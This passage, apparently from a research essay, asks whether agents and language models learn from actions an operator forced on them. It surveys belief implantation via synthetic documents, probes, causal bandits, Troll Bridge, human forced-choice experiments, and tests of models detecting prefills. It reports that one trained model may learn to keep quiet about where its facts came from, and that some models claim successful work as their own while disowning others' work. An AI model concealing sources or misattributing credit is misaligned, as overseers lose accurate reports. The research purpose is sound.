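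After reinforcement learning, a small model trained this way completed 83.1 percent of household tasks, compared with 76.8 percent for one trained to predict replies and 74.0 percent for one with neither kind of training. The method can correct only beliefs that the agent writes down, and it depends on the larger model to interpret the evidence correctly. Here too, the main results measure task success rather than beliefs.

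### Confidence without knowledge

Demonstrations often include explanations as well as commands. Suppose the demonstrator has read the manual and writes, "`tidy` only sorts lines, so it is safe to run." Training on this sentence makes the agent more likely to write it, but it could also teach the agent to declare commands safe without checking them.

An early result on factual questions suggests the worry is reasonable. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues varied how many of the training answers contained facts the model didn't already know. The model learned those answers much more slowly than answers that matched what it knew. As it learned them, its tendency to hallucinate, or make up false answers, rose in proportion. They concluded that models get most of their factual knowledge from original training on large amounts of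 text, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them to use it.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews later work that helps explain why. Kang and colleagues found that when a fine-tuned model is asked a question it can't answer, it imitates the training answers to other questions it couldn't answer at the time. If those answers were confident, its guess will be too. Sun and colleagues found that newly learned names also became more likely in unrelated contexts. The coding agent would make a similar error if it started describing `rm`, a command that really does delete files, as harmless.

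As in the prize-and-frog problem, the demonstrator's confidence comes from knowledge that the recording leaves out, so the imitator can copy only the confidence. A better script would present the evidence first, by listing the files, and then state the conclusion. Fine-tuning can still implant new facts, as the document experiments of Slocum and colleagues show, but they used tens of thousands of varied documents for each fact, far more than one confident sentence in a demonstration.

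### Someone else's words or the model's own

Demonstrations are off-policy data for a language model, because someone else chose the words. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) shows that fine-tuning on another model's text amounts to pulling the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. For each token the teacher wrote, the difference between the two is estimated by

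log p_teacher(y) − log p_student(y).

Training can't change the first term, and what remains is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. On-policy training starts from text that the model wrote itself.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much fine-tuning and reinforcement learning make a model forget. They trained a small Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can, with many settings. When the two methods produced similar skill at the new task, fine-tuning damaged unrelated skills more.

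The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from its original ones. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this as

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) · log [π₀(y) / π(y)],

where π₀ is the original model, π is the trained one, and the sum runs over possible answers y. In a small image-recognition experiment, this quantity explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting. In the language models, it explained 71 percent.

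Penalties for wrong answers don't seem to explain why reinforcement learning protected the old skills. A version that learned only from the model's own correct answers forgot about as little as the full method, while an off-policy method that included wrong answers forgot about as much as fine-tuning. In the image experiment, fine-tuning forgot least of all when its labels were correct and as close as possible to the model's original answers. So off-policy data can be harmless if they resemble what the model would have produced.

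The same conservatism preserves the coding agent's false belief. If sorting lines by hand works, on-policy training gives the agent no incentive to switch to `tidy`. Even if `tidy` would earn more reward, an agent that runs it once in 1,000 attempts has only a 1.6 percent chance of trying it at least once in a group of 16 attempts. The operator needs a way to introduce the command without replacing all of the agent's own work with someone else's.

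One possibility is on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own text and a teacher supplies the probabilities it would have given each next token. The teacher can be the same model with extra information. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a method in which a model that can see a demonstration teaches a copy that can't. Similarly, an agent that has read the scripted run could teach one that hasn't, turning what it learned by reading into lasting knowledge. If training compares their full probabilities at the moment of decision, it can raise the chance of `tidy` before the student has ever typed it. A method that checks only the words the student wrote gets much less information from the teacher.

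*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) used this approach to transfer lessons and instructions from a model's context into its weights. A small model taught safety instructions this way learned them better than a model taught the same instructions off-policy, and it scored about 4 percentage points higher on unrelated medical questions. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) develops a theory of why models forget less with this kind of distillation.

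How much a student forgets still depends on its teacher. In *OPDArena*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested on-policy distillation for mathematics with five models and a range of teachers. Students kept their other abilities when their teachers had been trained by reinforcement learning, but lost more of them when their teachers had been trained by fine-tuning. Forgetting also correlated more consistently with changes in the students' answers outside mathematics than with changes in their mathematical answers, so changes on the new task alone seem to predict forgetting less reliably than Shenfeld and colleagues suggested.

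Some of the damage from fine-tuning may be avoidable. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) compares ordinary fine-tuning with self-distillation and finds that both can cause severe forgetting when engineers choose settings only for performance on the new task. It argues that fine-tuning causes much less forgetting when engineers also choose settings to preserve old skills.

Another possibility is to mix expert examples into reinforcement learning, as LUFFY, the method in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (2025), does for mathematics problems. Setlur and colleagues describe a version with one expert solution and seven of the model's own attempts in each group. Each solution's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If only the expert solution succeeds, it scores about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4. Without the expert solution,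 all the attempts would fail equally and the model would have nothing to learn from. LUFFY also adjusts the importance ratios that determine how much the expert's steps count.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model's rewards on a hard set of problems fell to zero with on-policy training alone but rose steadily with LUFFY. Each of three models scored 3.6 to 8.0 points higher with LUFFY than with on-policy training.

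By the same arithmetic, a scripted run would be useless if the agent's seven attempts succeeded by sorting the lines by hand and the operator's run succeeded with `tidy`. Every attempt would score zero, and the agent would learn nothing from the group. The operator should therefore pick a project so large that sorting by hand fails. Even then, LUFFY would reward the use of `tidy`, and the agent could learn to type it while still expecting it to delete files. With the masked openings of Setlur and colleagues, the agent would mainly learn what to do after `tidy` has run.

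### Testing a corrected belief

An agent that has started to type `tidy` may have learned only the habit. To find out, an operator could adapt the tests that Slocum and colleagues used on false facts, which they implanted mostly through documents rather than actions:

- Ask how much backup space a company would need if it ran `tidy` on 500 projects every night. An agent that still expects deletions should ask for a lot.
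- Have the agent build an automatic release process that includes sorting the lines, and see whether it uses `tidy` and whether it copies all the files first.
- Tell the agent that `tidy` wiped somebody's project, and see whether it points to the 40 surviving files or gives in at once.
- Train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, on statements that are known to be true or false. Then apply it to the statement that `tidy` leaves every file in place.

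No single test is enough to show that a model believes something. Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model by three methods. Directly editing the weights that seemed to store a fact worked poorly on most tests. Facts stated in the model's instructions passed the standard probe, but the model often abandoned them in an argument. Facts taught by training on documents mostly survived, even after the researchers told the model that it had been trained on something false. Letting another model trained on such documents reason for longer made almost no difference.

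They also trained a stricter probe to find any internal difference between planted falsehoods and true statements. It identified most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. An internal difference doesn't prove disbelief, because the probe may have detected some other effect of the training. The invented documents, for example, contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text. The effect of plausibility is encouraging for operators, since "`tidy` doesn't delete files" is true and fits with everything else the agent will see.

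Resistance to challenge is not always a good sign. If a user produces a log showing that a new version of `tidy` deleted files, a good agent should change its mind. An agent that dismissed the log would hold its belief deeply but be no easier to correct than before.

Training an agent to pass a test can make its scores harder to trust. Sutradhar and Roger rewarded their model for acting on facts in its instructions without mentioning the source. Its scores rose, but they warn that the model may only have learned to keep quiet about the source. They therefore also checked whether its internal activity pointed to words such as "false" and "wrong" when it read an invented fact. The original model's activity did, but the trained model's mostly didn't, which is some evidence that the training changed more than the model's wording.

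Nobody seems to have run this full set of tests on a belief that forced actions were meant to correct. The simplest addition would be the measurement from ECHO. Before and after training, the operator could record the probability the agent assigns to an unchanged file listing after `tidy` runs in projects that were not in the script. The same check on `rm` would show whether the agent had learned something about `tidy` or had just stopped expecting any command to delete files.

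## Do results from forced actions carry over to the agent's free choices?

A robot can learn everything possible from being forced to cross a bridge and still have good reason not to cross by itself. It learns that the bridge held while an operator was in control, but this may not show what will happen when the robot crosses by choice.

### Two to one, however many crossings

Suppose the robot considers three hypotheses: the bridge always holds, it always fails, or it holds only when an operator forces the crossing, perhaps because the operator has a rescuer standing by with a rope. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each hypothesis predicts every outcome with certainty.

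| Hypothesis | Before | After 1 forced success | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always holds | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Always fails | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| Holds only when forced | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The first success rules out "always fails". The two remaining hypotheses both predict success on every forced crossing, so their odds stay at two to one through the next 99 crossings. The robot's predicted chance of success on a free crossing therefore rises from 0.10 to 0.67 after the first success and stays at 0.67.

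If a road trip is worth 0.5 and a failed crossing 0, as before, that estimate is enough to make the robot cross by choice. But if the priors of "always holds" and "holds only when forced" were swapped, the estimate would stop at 0.33. A robot that plans one trip ahead would then take the road forever without making any error in reasoning.

Even then, a successful forced crossing greatly reduces the number of later trips needed to justify an experiment. Before it, a free crossing would lose 0.45 on average compared with the road and offer a 5 percent chance of gaining 0.5 on every later trip, so the robot would need 18 later trips to break even. After one forced success, it would need only one later trip.

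The robot may believe that what happens on a forced crossing happens only when it is forced to cross. Only a crossing that this belief doesn't treat as a special case can settle whether the belief is right. Which crossings qualify depends on why the robot thinks forcing matters. If it thinks the rescuer's rope makes the difference, a forced crossing without the rescuer there is enough. If it thinks the operator steers better than it does, the robot has to do the steering. If it has no particular reason, it has to choose to cross on its own.

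Without a particular reason to think a crossing succeeds only when forced, a robot shouldn't take the idea very seriously. The essay *Musings on Exploration* argues that a law that applies to only one action takes extra bits to describe. If "holds only when forced" took ten more bits than "always holds", then under AIXI's prior a single forced success would raise the robot's estimate for a free crossing to 0.999. A commenter on the essay objects that some simple hypotheses predict well until a critical moment and then change. Still, a robot that has seen a rescuer has much better reason than one that hasn't to think success depends on being forced.

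### A casino that pays forced players more

Forced and free actions can also have different results because an agent's inclinations can carry information about the payoffs. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) describes a casino with two slot machines that adjust their payouts to the player. The casino can predict which machine a gambler will pick from whether the gambler is drunk and whether the machines are blinking, but the gamblers don't know this. The four combinations of these conditions are equally common, and the casino sets each machine's chance of winning separately for each combination.

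| Gambler | Blinking? | Drawn to | Machine 1 pays | Machine 2 pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | no | machine 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober | yes | machine 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Drunk | no | machine 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Drunk | yes | machine 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Gamblers are always drawn to the worse machine, and those who follow their urge win 15 percent of the time. The law requires a payout of at least 30 percent, so state inspectors recruit gamblers from the floor and pay them to play a machine picked at random. These forced plays win 30 percent of the time on either machine, so the casino passes the inspection.

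In the icy bridge example, randomising was the best remedy because it kept the operator's reasons from distorting the log. Here, randomising also gives the correct value of P(win | do(machine 1)), 0.30, but a gambler who goes back to playing freely wins only half as often. This is because drink and blinking lights influence both the choice and the payout, and the gambler can notice their influence only as an urge.

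The remedy is to stop gamblers just before they play, record which machine they were about to choose, and only then randomise. Sorted by urge, the same forced plays show a 15 percent win rate for following it and 45 percent for going against it. The general rule is to choose the action a that maximises

E(Yₐ | x),

where x is the action the agent was about to take and Yₐ is the payout if it takes a instead. In this casino, gamblers should always do the opposite of what they feel like doing.

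Bareinboim and colleagues simulated rounds of 1,000 plays. A standard learning algorithm that ignored the urge did no better than picking at random, winning about 150 fewer plays than an ideal player who could see the hidden factors. An algorithm that treated the urge as an observation won 11 fewer than the ideal player, and the best algorithm won about 1 fewer. This last one started with records of ordinary gamblers, which already showed what following the urge pays, so it only had to learn what resisting it pays.

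In a second version of the casino, the machine with the higher win rate in forced plays is the wrong one for half the gamblers. Under random assignment, gamblers win 37.5 percent of the time on machine 2 and 35 percent of the time on machine 1. But gamblers who are drawn to machine 2 win only 15 percent of the time there, and would win 30 percent on machine 1.

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the best policy that uses the intended action never does worse than the best policy that ignores it. The two do equally well if no hidden factor influences both the choice and the outcome. That condition could easily fail for a delivery robot. The robot might tend to pick the bridge when its battery is low, because the bridge is shorter, even though a low battery makes it stall on the slope. If the learner doesn't receive the battery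 level, forced crossings at random times would make the bridge look safer than it is when the robot would pick it. The intended action would help here because it gives the learner information about the battery, much as it did about the bear in the forest example.

*Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) calls this procedure counterfactual randomisation, because it replaces the action without erasing the agent's natural choice. It requires a way to read that choice, which is usually easy with an override because the policy has already selected an action when the operator steps in. In a scripted rollout, there may be no choice to record unless engineers run the policy alongside the script and log what it would have done.

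### Exploring and deciding

Other people's reactions can depend on why an agent acted. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses this as one of several problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about. Such an agent can predict its own behaviour, which makes it hard to evaluate actions it knows it won't take. To calculate the expected reward given such an action, it has to divide by the probability of taking that action, which is zero.

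A little uncertainty makes the calculation possible but doesn't make the answer sensible. In one example, an agent almost always takes the left path, but a cosmic ray could damage its circuits and send it right. The agent expects the right path to go badly because it would only go right if its circuits were damaged. If this is its only reason for going left, it is making a mistake that it won't discover by going left.

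One solution is to make the agent take every action occasionally, at moments it can't predict. If it could tell when it wasn't about to explore, it could treat ordinary steps as a different case and fail to apply what it learned from exploring. A rule that makes the agent do something else whenever it's too sure of its next action would keep exploration unpredictable.

Forced actions only show what happens when the agent acts unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. The interviewer may not foresee a theft caused by a random exploratory step, or may see no point in punishing a one-off theft, but would distrust an applicant whose policy is to steal. An agent that learned only from its exploratory thefts could therefore wrongly conclude that stealing is worthwhile.

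The owner of a private bridge might similarly ignore one stray robot but charge a toll to a company whose robots cross by design. No number of stray crossings would reveal the toll. This problem arises only when something in the environment responds to the agent's policy or reasons. A bridge's planks don't, so the problem matters much more for beliefs about customers, competitors or other AI systems than for beliefs about the strength of a bridge.

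### The troll under the bridge

In an extreme version of the problem, forcing an agent to act makes its beliefs worse. Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which credits the results to Sam Eisenstat, describes a troll who blows up a bridge if an agent crosses it "for a dumb reason", and random exploration can count as one. In *Musings on Exploration*, crossing safely is worth 1, an explosion 0 and staying put 0.5, the same payoffs as the delivery robot's.

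Suppose the troll treats an operator's override as a dumb reason too. Every forced crossing then ends in an explosion, though a crossing the robot chose on its merits would succeed. Say the robot starts with a probability of 0.85 for "always fails", 0.10 for "always holds" and 0.05 for "fails only when forced", so it gives a free crossing a 0.15 chance of success. The first explosion rules out "always holds" and lowers that chance to 0.05/0.90, or about 0.06, which strengthens the robot's false belief that it can't cross. Further explosions don't change the chance.

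A simple reinforcement learner that starts out pessimistic may also never learn to cross, while one that starts out optimistic crosses by choice, gets its reward and keeps crossing. Demski therefore doesn't consider this version the real point of the problem, and sees nothing wrong with a learner avoiding an action that has turned out badly every time it tried it.

The real Troll Bridge problem concerns agents that reason logically, and they fail it whatever they believed at the start. The agent looks for proofs about what each action leads to and takes the action with the best proven payoff. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses and the agent's logic is inconsistent, meaning it can prove contradictions.

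Suppose the agent has a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, but crosses anyway. Then it must also have a proof that crossing leads to something better. Its logic contradicts itself, so the troll blows up the bridge. So if the agent can prove that crossing leads to an explosion, crossing does lead to an explosion. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S can also prove S. The agent therefore proves that crossing leads to an explosion, and doesn't cross. If its logic is consistent, the bridge would have held.

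Forcing the agent to explore doesn't solve the problem if the troll also punishes exploration, because a similar proof still works. Demski reports that one kind of agent, which learns to predict logical facts, might cross successfully for a long time, then discover the proof and stop. Such an agent can lose a true belief to a bad argument even after many successful crossings it chose freely.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes one proposed solution, in which the agent separates what would happen if it crossed from what it would infer on learning that it had crossed. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski argues that the two answers should still agree in real situations, because otherwise someone could sell the agent a set of bets that is certain to lose. Demski outlines how an agent might satisfy both requirements but hasn't constructed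 one.

*Musings on Exploration* considers the troll unfair because it attacks randomised trials, which are one of the best ways to learn about cause and effect. Similar trolls could defeat almost any learner that explores, possibly including humans. That seems right, and designers of delivery robots don't need to plan for trolls. But forced actions can also fail for ordinary reasons. An operator with a slow remote control may drive a robot off a bridge that the robot could have crossed easily by itself. If forced crossings keep failing, the operator should check the controls before letting the robot learn that the bridge is impassable.

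### Making forced crossings less special

Forcing actions at random moments removes the bias in the operator's choices and prevents the agent from knowing beforehand which steps will be forced. It doesn't remove the rescuer, and in the casino it produced the inspectors' misleading 30 percent, so the operator should also log what the agent was about to do. Random timing is less safe because it includes bad moments, and forcing actions forever, like exploring forever, ends in disaster if some actions are irreversible. *Musings on Exploration* gives the examples of launching a nuclear arsenal and flying downward when already near the ground. An operator can choose at random from moments and actions that someone has already checked, but the results then apply only to cases like those.

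Another option is to leave forced steps unmarked, so that the agent has no label it can use to learn a separate rule for them. This works badly if forced and free actions really do have different results. In the casino, a learner that pooled 100 forced plays and 100 free ones would expect to win 22.5 percent of the time, which is wrong for both kinds of play. A capable agent may also recognize forced steps without a label. A robot that knows it never picks the bridge can infer that the operator picked it, and some language models notice prefills.

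Leaving forced steps unmarked also misleads the agent about its own past, and an agent that finds out has reason to doubt the operator's other records. It is more honest to tell the agent in advance that some steps will be forced, and to tell it which ones afterwards. Patients in medical trials often accept a similar arrangement. Once the agent knows which steps were forced, it may discount them, but it can also compare them with its free ones.

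If the agent suspects that a safety net explains its success, the operator can remove the net where a fall would do little harm, such as over shallow water with no cargo. This is still riskier than keeping the net, and the agent may doubt that a crossing over shallow water is good evidence about deep water. The agent also has to believe that the net is gone. Suppose "holds only when forced" means only that a rescuer saves the robot during forced crossings, and the robot thinks there's an even chance that one is hiding nearby. A successful crossing then raises the odds that the bridge holds from 2 to 1 to just 4 to 1, whereas a robot that trusted the operator would be certain that it holds. The test is therefore less useful to an operator who has hidden safety nets in the past.

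The most direct test is to let the agent choose. The operator can change one thing at a time, first letting the robot cross by choice with the rescuer present, then sending the rescuer home. If the robot still prefers the road, the operator can offer extra reward for a successful crossing. Offering the reward involves no deception, but the robot's estimate of what crossing is normally worth must exclude it. The reward also changes the robot's reasons for crossing, which could matter if a toll collector or a troll responds to those reasons.

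Free crossings are also the most dangerous for the robot if forcing really did make the difference, and a few of them may not be conclusive. With the earlier success rates of 0.9 for a bridge that holds and 0.2 for one that doesn't, one free success raises the odds that the bridge holds from 2:1 to 9:1. One free failure instead lowers them to 1:4 and the predicted chance of success to 0.34, so the robot goes back to the road. More forced crossings can't change those odds, so the operator would have to get the robot to choose the bridge again.

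## Do people and language models discount actions they did not choose?

A slot machine pays out equally often whether a player chooses it or someone tells the player to use it, so a learner who gives the forced play less weight is making a mistake. Some reinforcement learners give forced actions less weight through a formula that uses importance ratios. People and language models have no such formula, so we need experiments to find out whether they also discount forced actions.

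### People who follow instructions

*Information about action outcomes differentially affects learning from self-determined versus imposed choices* (Chambon, Théro and colleagues, 2020) reports four experiments in which people made a long series of choices and won or lost money. About a hundred people took part, according to *We prefer good news when it validates our own choices* (2020), a summary from the Paris university ENS. Some choices were free, and for others the computer told people which option to select, though they still pressed the key themselves (*We Learn Faster When We Aren’t Told What Choices to Make*, Scientific American).

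The researchers then estimated how far each outcome had shifted people's expectations. They used a model that, like a standard reinforcement learner, moves an expectation part of the way towards each new result. This fraction, called the learning rate, can differ between outcomes that are better than expected and outcomes that are worse. After free choices, people's learning rate was higher for better-than-expected outcomes, but after forced choices it was the same for both kinds.

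People learned from forced choices, and in a more balanced way than from free choices. The table uses invented learning rates to illustrate what this could mean for someone who expects an option to succeed only 20 percent of the time.

| | Free choices | Forced choices |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate for good news | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Learning rate for bad news | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Estimate after one success | 0.52 | 0.40 |
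| Long-run estimate if the option really succeeds half the time | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The last row is pα₊ / (pα₊ + (1 − p)α₋), where p is the true success rate and α₊ and α₋ are the learning rates for good and bad news. With these numbers, a success after a free choice corrects undue pessimism faster than a success after a forced one, but free choices eventually make the person far too optimistic. An operator who forced the choices would wait a little longer for the correction but end up with a more accurate learner.

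People gave extra weight to outcomes that confirmed their choice. When the experiment also showed what the rejected option would have paid, they learned more from seeing that it would have lost than from seeing that it would have won. The bias was the same whether they chose by pressing a key or by holding back, so it seems to depend on making the decision rather than on the physical movement.

The bias may even be useful. In simulations by Chambon and colleagues, learners with this pattern of learning rates earned the most, whether rewards were common or rare. ENS adds that their results also varied less. A learner with inflated estimates can therefore still choose well, as long as it ranks the options correctly.

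### Less learning or less bias?

An earlier experiment suggests that people also learn less from forced choices overall. Sidarus, Palminteri and Chambon (2019), in *Cost-benefit trade-offs in decision-making and learning*, had 20 people press a left or right key. One key paid off 75 percent of the time and the other 25 percent, and these odds swapped without warning. People chose freely on some trials and were told which key to press on others, in an unpredictable order. The researchers told them to learn equally from both kinds of trial, and pressing the other key on an instructed trial reduced their earnings.

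People's learning rates were lower on instructed trials, even when they were told to press the key they already thought was better. The rates were lowest when the instruction went against their own estimate. This second result is the most worrying for an operator, because correcting a mistaken belief usually means forcing an action the agent thinks is bad. Sidarus and colleagues suspect that the conflict between obeying the instruction and earning rewards interferes with learning.

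These two findings may overlap. None of the eight models that Sidarus and colleagues compared had separate learning rates for good and bad news. People who choose freely mostly pick the better key, so they mostly get good news. If they overweight good news, a model with a single learning rate will make them look like fast learners on free trials. Some of the apparent drop in learning on instructed trials could therefore be a drop in this bias toward good news, though it is hard to say how much. The tasks also differed, since only Sidarus and colleagues put distracting arrows around each instruction.

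Habit makes both results harder to interpret, because a person who tends to repeat choices regardless of the outcome behaves much like one who learns little from bad news. *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning* reanalysed an earlier experiment with 20 people and found that their apparent tendency to learn more from good news than from bad disappeared once the model allowed for a habit that grew gradually.

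Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran show in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?* that even models that allow for habit can find a bias that isn't there. They simulated learners that had habits but weighed good and bad news equally, and the standard analysis still found a bias in nearly every experiment they imitated. In one common design, the false result disappeared only after about 7,000 choices per person, whereas real experiments usually have 200 to 400.

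They then applied a stricter test to ten published experiments, including the four by Chambon and colleagues. Five of the ten showed a real bias on one measure and four on another. Of Chambon's four, one showed it on both measures, two on only one, and one on neither. Together, the ten experiments still gave strong evidence of a bias, so it probably exists but is smaller and less dependable than the original analyses suggested.

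Habit may also explain part of the difference between free and forced choices. In *The influence of reward and loss outcomes after free- and forced-tasks*, people switched between two tasks and were more likely to repeat a task they had chosen than one the experimenters had assigned. Stable preferences for one task explained only part of this. Rewards influenced the next choice more after free tasks than after forced ones in only two of the four experiments. So a free choice may create a stronger habit than a forced one, as well as a different belief, and the two are hard to separate in studies that infer beliefs from later choices.

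On balance, the evidence that people learn with less bias from forced choices is stronger than the evidence that they learn less from them, and neither suggests that people ignore the results. But people in these experiments always knew which choices were forced, while a language model often has to infer this from the text.

### How models react to their own text

If a model can't distinguish its own words from an operator's, it has no basis for discounting the operator's. Asvin G. and Lindsey looked for signs of this ability in a model's certainty about the next token, which they measured by its entropy:

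H = − Σ p(w) · log p(w),

where p(w) is the probability that the model gives to token w. With natural logarithms, entropy is in units called nats, and a fair coin flip has 0.69 of them. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model with 70 billion parameters, had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web pages. The first figure is like being 99.7 percent sure of one word when there is a single alternative. The second is like choosing evenly among almost six words.

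That comparison alone proves little, since web pages may be less predictable than chat replies. The researchers had five models from different developers answer the same 20 prompts, and had each model read all the answers. Each model's predictions were most certain on its own answers. If Llama's answers had only been easier to predict, the other four models' predictions would have been most certain on them too. Overall, entropy was three to four times lower on a model's own text than on other text.

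The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew steadily with size. At around 70 billion, a model's entropy was 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on its own answers than on other models' answers. Today's leading models are far more capable than these, so the effect may well be stronger in them, though the trend is only suggestive.

The effect comes from post-training. The researchers tested OLMo-3, a 32-billion-parameter model, at its published training stages. The pretrained model showed no effect. After fine-tuning on sample replies, the model was more certain of its own text, but only when that text appeared in the assistant's turn. Training on pairs of better and worse answers extended the effect to the model's own text anywhere, and reinforcement learning then strengthened it.

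The first two of these stages train the model on text it didn't write. A model can therefore come to react differently to its own words without training on them, and an operator can't assume that training on demonstrations will reduce this difference.

Surprise explains part of the effect. The surprise of a token is −log p, so a token that the model considered unlikely has a high value. The researchers added single tokens to a text, some likely and some unlikely, and measured how the model's entropy changed. The change roughly followed a straight line:

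ΔH / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β,

where S is the token's surprise, H is the entropy before it, and a and β are constants. A token that is more surprising than expected makes the model less certain about what comes next. In chat replies β was strongly negative, so the model became more certain even when a token was exactly as surprising as expected. When the researchers artificially strengthened the model's internal signal for surprise, its entropy rose, which shows that the signal is a cause and not just a by-product.

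Some of what looks like self-recognition may only be a reaction to unexpected words, regardless of who wrote them. A forced action is nearly always unexpected. If a coding agent would type `tidy` once in 1,000 attempts, the command has a surprisal of 6.9 nats when it appears in the agent's own turn, and the agent should become less sure of what follows. This uncertainty is different from discounting the result, and it might even make the agent easier to correct.

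### Noticing a prefill and going along with it

Models can also report that a prefill isn't theirs, and they seem to do this differently. For example, Asvin G. and Lindsey asked Llama to think of a food and then report whether someone else had written the start of its answer. After Llama had answered freely, they replaced its stored record of the question with the record of a question about haggis. Llama then attributed its own answer to someone else. This happened in all eight topics they tried, for at least one timing of the swap, and the surprise signal played no part. The model apparently compares what it said with what it had planned to say, and only when it is about to give a verdict.

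Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 flags some of the prefills that oppose its preferences. They measured whether a model noticed a prefill separately from whether it resisted it. They used harmless preferences, such as indie games over blockbusters, and kept only those that a model expressed consistently across seven wordings of the question. They inserted text that argued for the other option. They counted the prefill as detected if the model said, when asked, that the text wasn't its own, and as resisted if the model's final answer moved away from the option the text favoured.

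Claude Opus 4.5 often did one without the other.

| Where the inserted text stood | Flagged it but went along | Resisted without flagging it |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| An earlier reply | 4% | 28% |
| The reasoning before the answer | 11% | 25% |

Across all models and kinds of prefill, detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.08). Resistance depended much more on whether the prefill agreed with the model's preference. The odds of resisting were 6.5 to 32 times higher, depending on the model, when the prefill opposed that preference.

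A model that returns to its old answer may therefore just have a firm preference, regardless of who it thinks wrote the text. The same applies to beliefs. If an operator makes a coding agent "decide" to run `tidy` and the agent then backs out, this shows that the agent still expects trouble from `tidy`, but not that it knew about the operator or would have ignored the 40 surviving files.

Many models are poor at detection. Only four of the eight in the preference test did better than chance. Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier paper by Cywiński and colleagues. According to its title, current models "seem to rarely detect" tampering with their reasoning. In a further test, 14 models read conversations in which the researchers had replaced one of the assistant's turns. Anthropic's models did consistently better than the rest. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, rated a replaced turn as more suspicious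 than an original one about 80 percent of the time. But when the researchers only asked for the next reply, models almost never objected to the replaced turn, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did.

The results also varied a lot with the setting. Opus 4.5 was good at recognising its own work in long coding sessions but close to chance in ordinary chats, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. When Wang and colleagues warned models beforehand about possible prefills, the models detected more of the prefills but also denied writing more of their own text.

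Google's Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a coding session as their own if it had succeeded, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successes. A model's answer to "did you write this?" can therefore reflect something like credit or blame as well as authorship. Wang and colleagues also cite Khullar and colleagues, who found that models judge the same action more favourably when it appears to be their own.

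If selective credit carried over to learning, an agent might accept a forced success as evidence but dismiss a forced failure as someone else's mistake. That would do no harm with `tidy`, where the operator wants the agent to learn from a success. It would be a problem if the operator were trying to show an overconfident agent that a command deletes files. But these tests recorded models' answers about who had written something, and did not measure what the models learned from it.

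### Claude at the slot machines

*In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) measured learning in Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model, using a written version of the task from Chambon and colleagues. The model read a list of past plays on two slot machines and picked the next machine. In some rounds, all 40 plays were its own. In others, 40 extra plays, split equally between the machines, were mixed in and described as plays by "someone else".

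The model learned from the extra plays. By the end of a round, it earned an average of 0.02 points less per play than it would have by always choosing the better machine, compared with 0.07 less without the extra plays. Its learning rates followed the human pattern. For its own plays, the rate was 0.35 for good news and 0.08 for bad news, while a single rate for both best fitted its learning from the other player's plays.

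Claude may have picked up this pattern from human writing. But Schubert and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch to earn as much as possible in such games, and these networks showed the same difference between free and forced plays. They were not trained on human writing, so the pattern may instead be a good way to play.

The experiment doesn't quite answer the question about forced actions, because a play by someone else is closer to a demonstration than to an override, where the action is attributed to the agent. The improvement also shows only that the extra plays had some influence, not that they counted as much as freely chosen ones. Testing that would require comparing 40 free and 40 forced plays with 80 free ones, keeping the number of plays on each machine the same. And the model learned only by reading, with no change to its weights, so the result is weak evidence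 about training.

### How to measure discounting

A direct test could use a coding agent and two invented commands with meaningless names, so that the agent has no strong expectations about either. The agent picks one, and a coin flip decides whether that command runs or the operator substitutes the other. The terminal's output depends only on which command runs, so a good reasoner should learn as much from a substituted command as from one it picked.

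Before and after each run, the researchers would record the probability that the agent gives to the correct reply in a new project. They could then calculate the weight of a forced run as

w = (change in log odds after a forced run) / (change in log odds after a free run).

Suppose the probability starts at 0.10. A free run raises it to 0.50, which multiplies the odds by 9. A forced run raises it only to 0.25, which multiplies the odds by 3. Then w = log 3 / log 9 = 0.5, so the agent gives a forced run half the weight of a free one. A weight of 1 would mean no discounting, and 0 would mean the agent learned nothing from the forced run.

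The researchers could also ask a separate copy of the agent whether it had picked the command itself, since asking the agent directly might make it suspicious. If w were low only in runs where the copy noticed the substitution, recognising the substitution would probably be the cause of the low w. If w were close to 1 even in those runs, models could recognise forced actions without discounting them. The researchers should also tell some agents truthfully which steps the operator chose, since people in the human experiments had that information.

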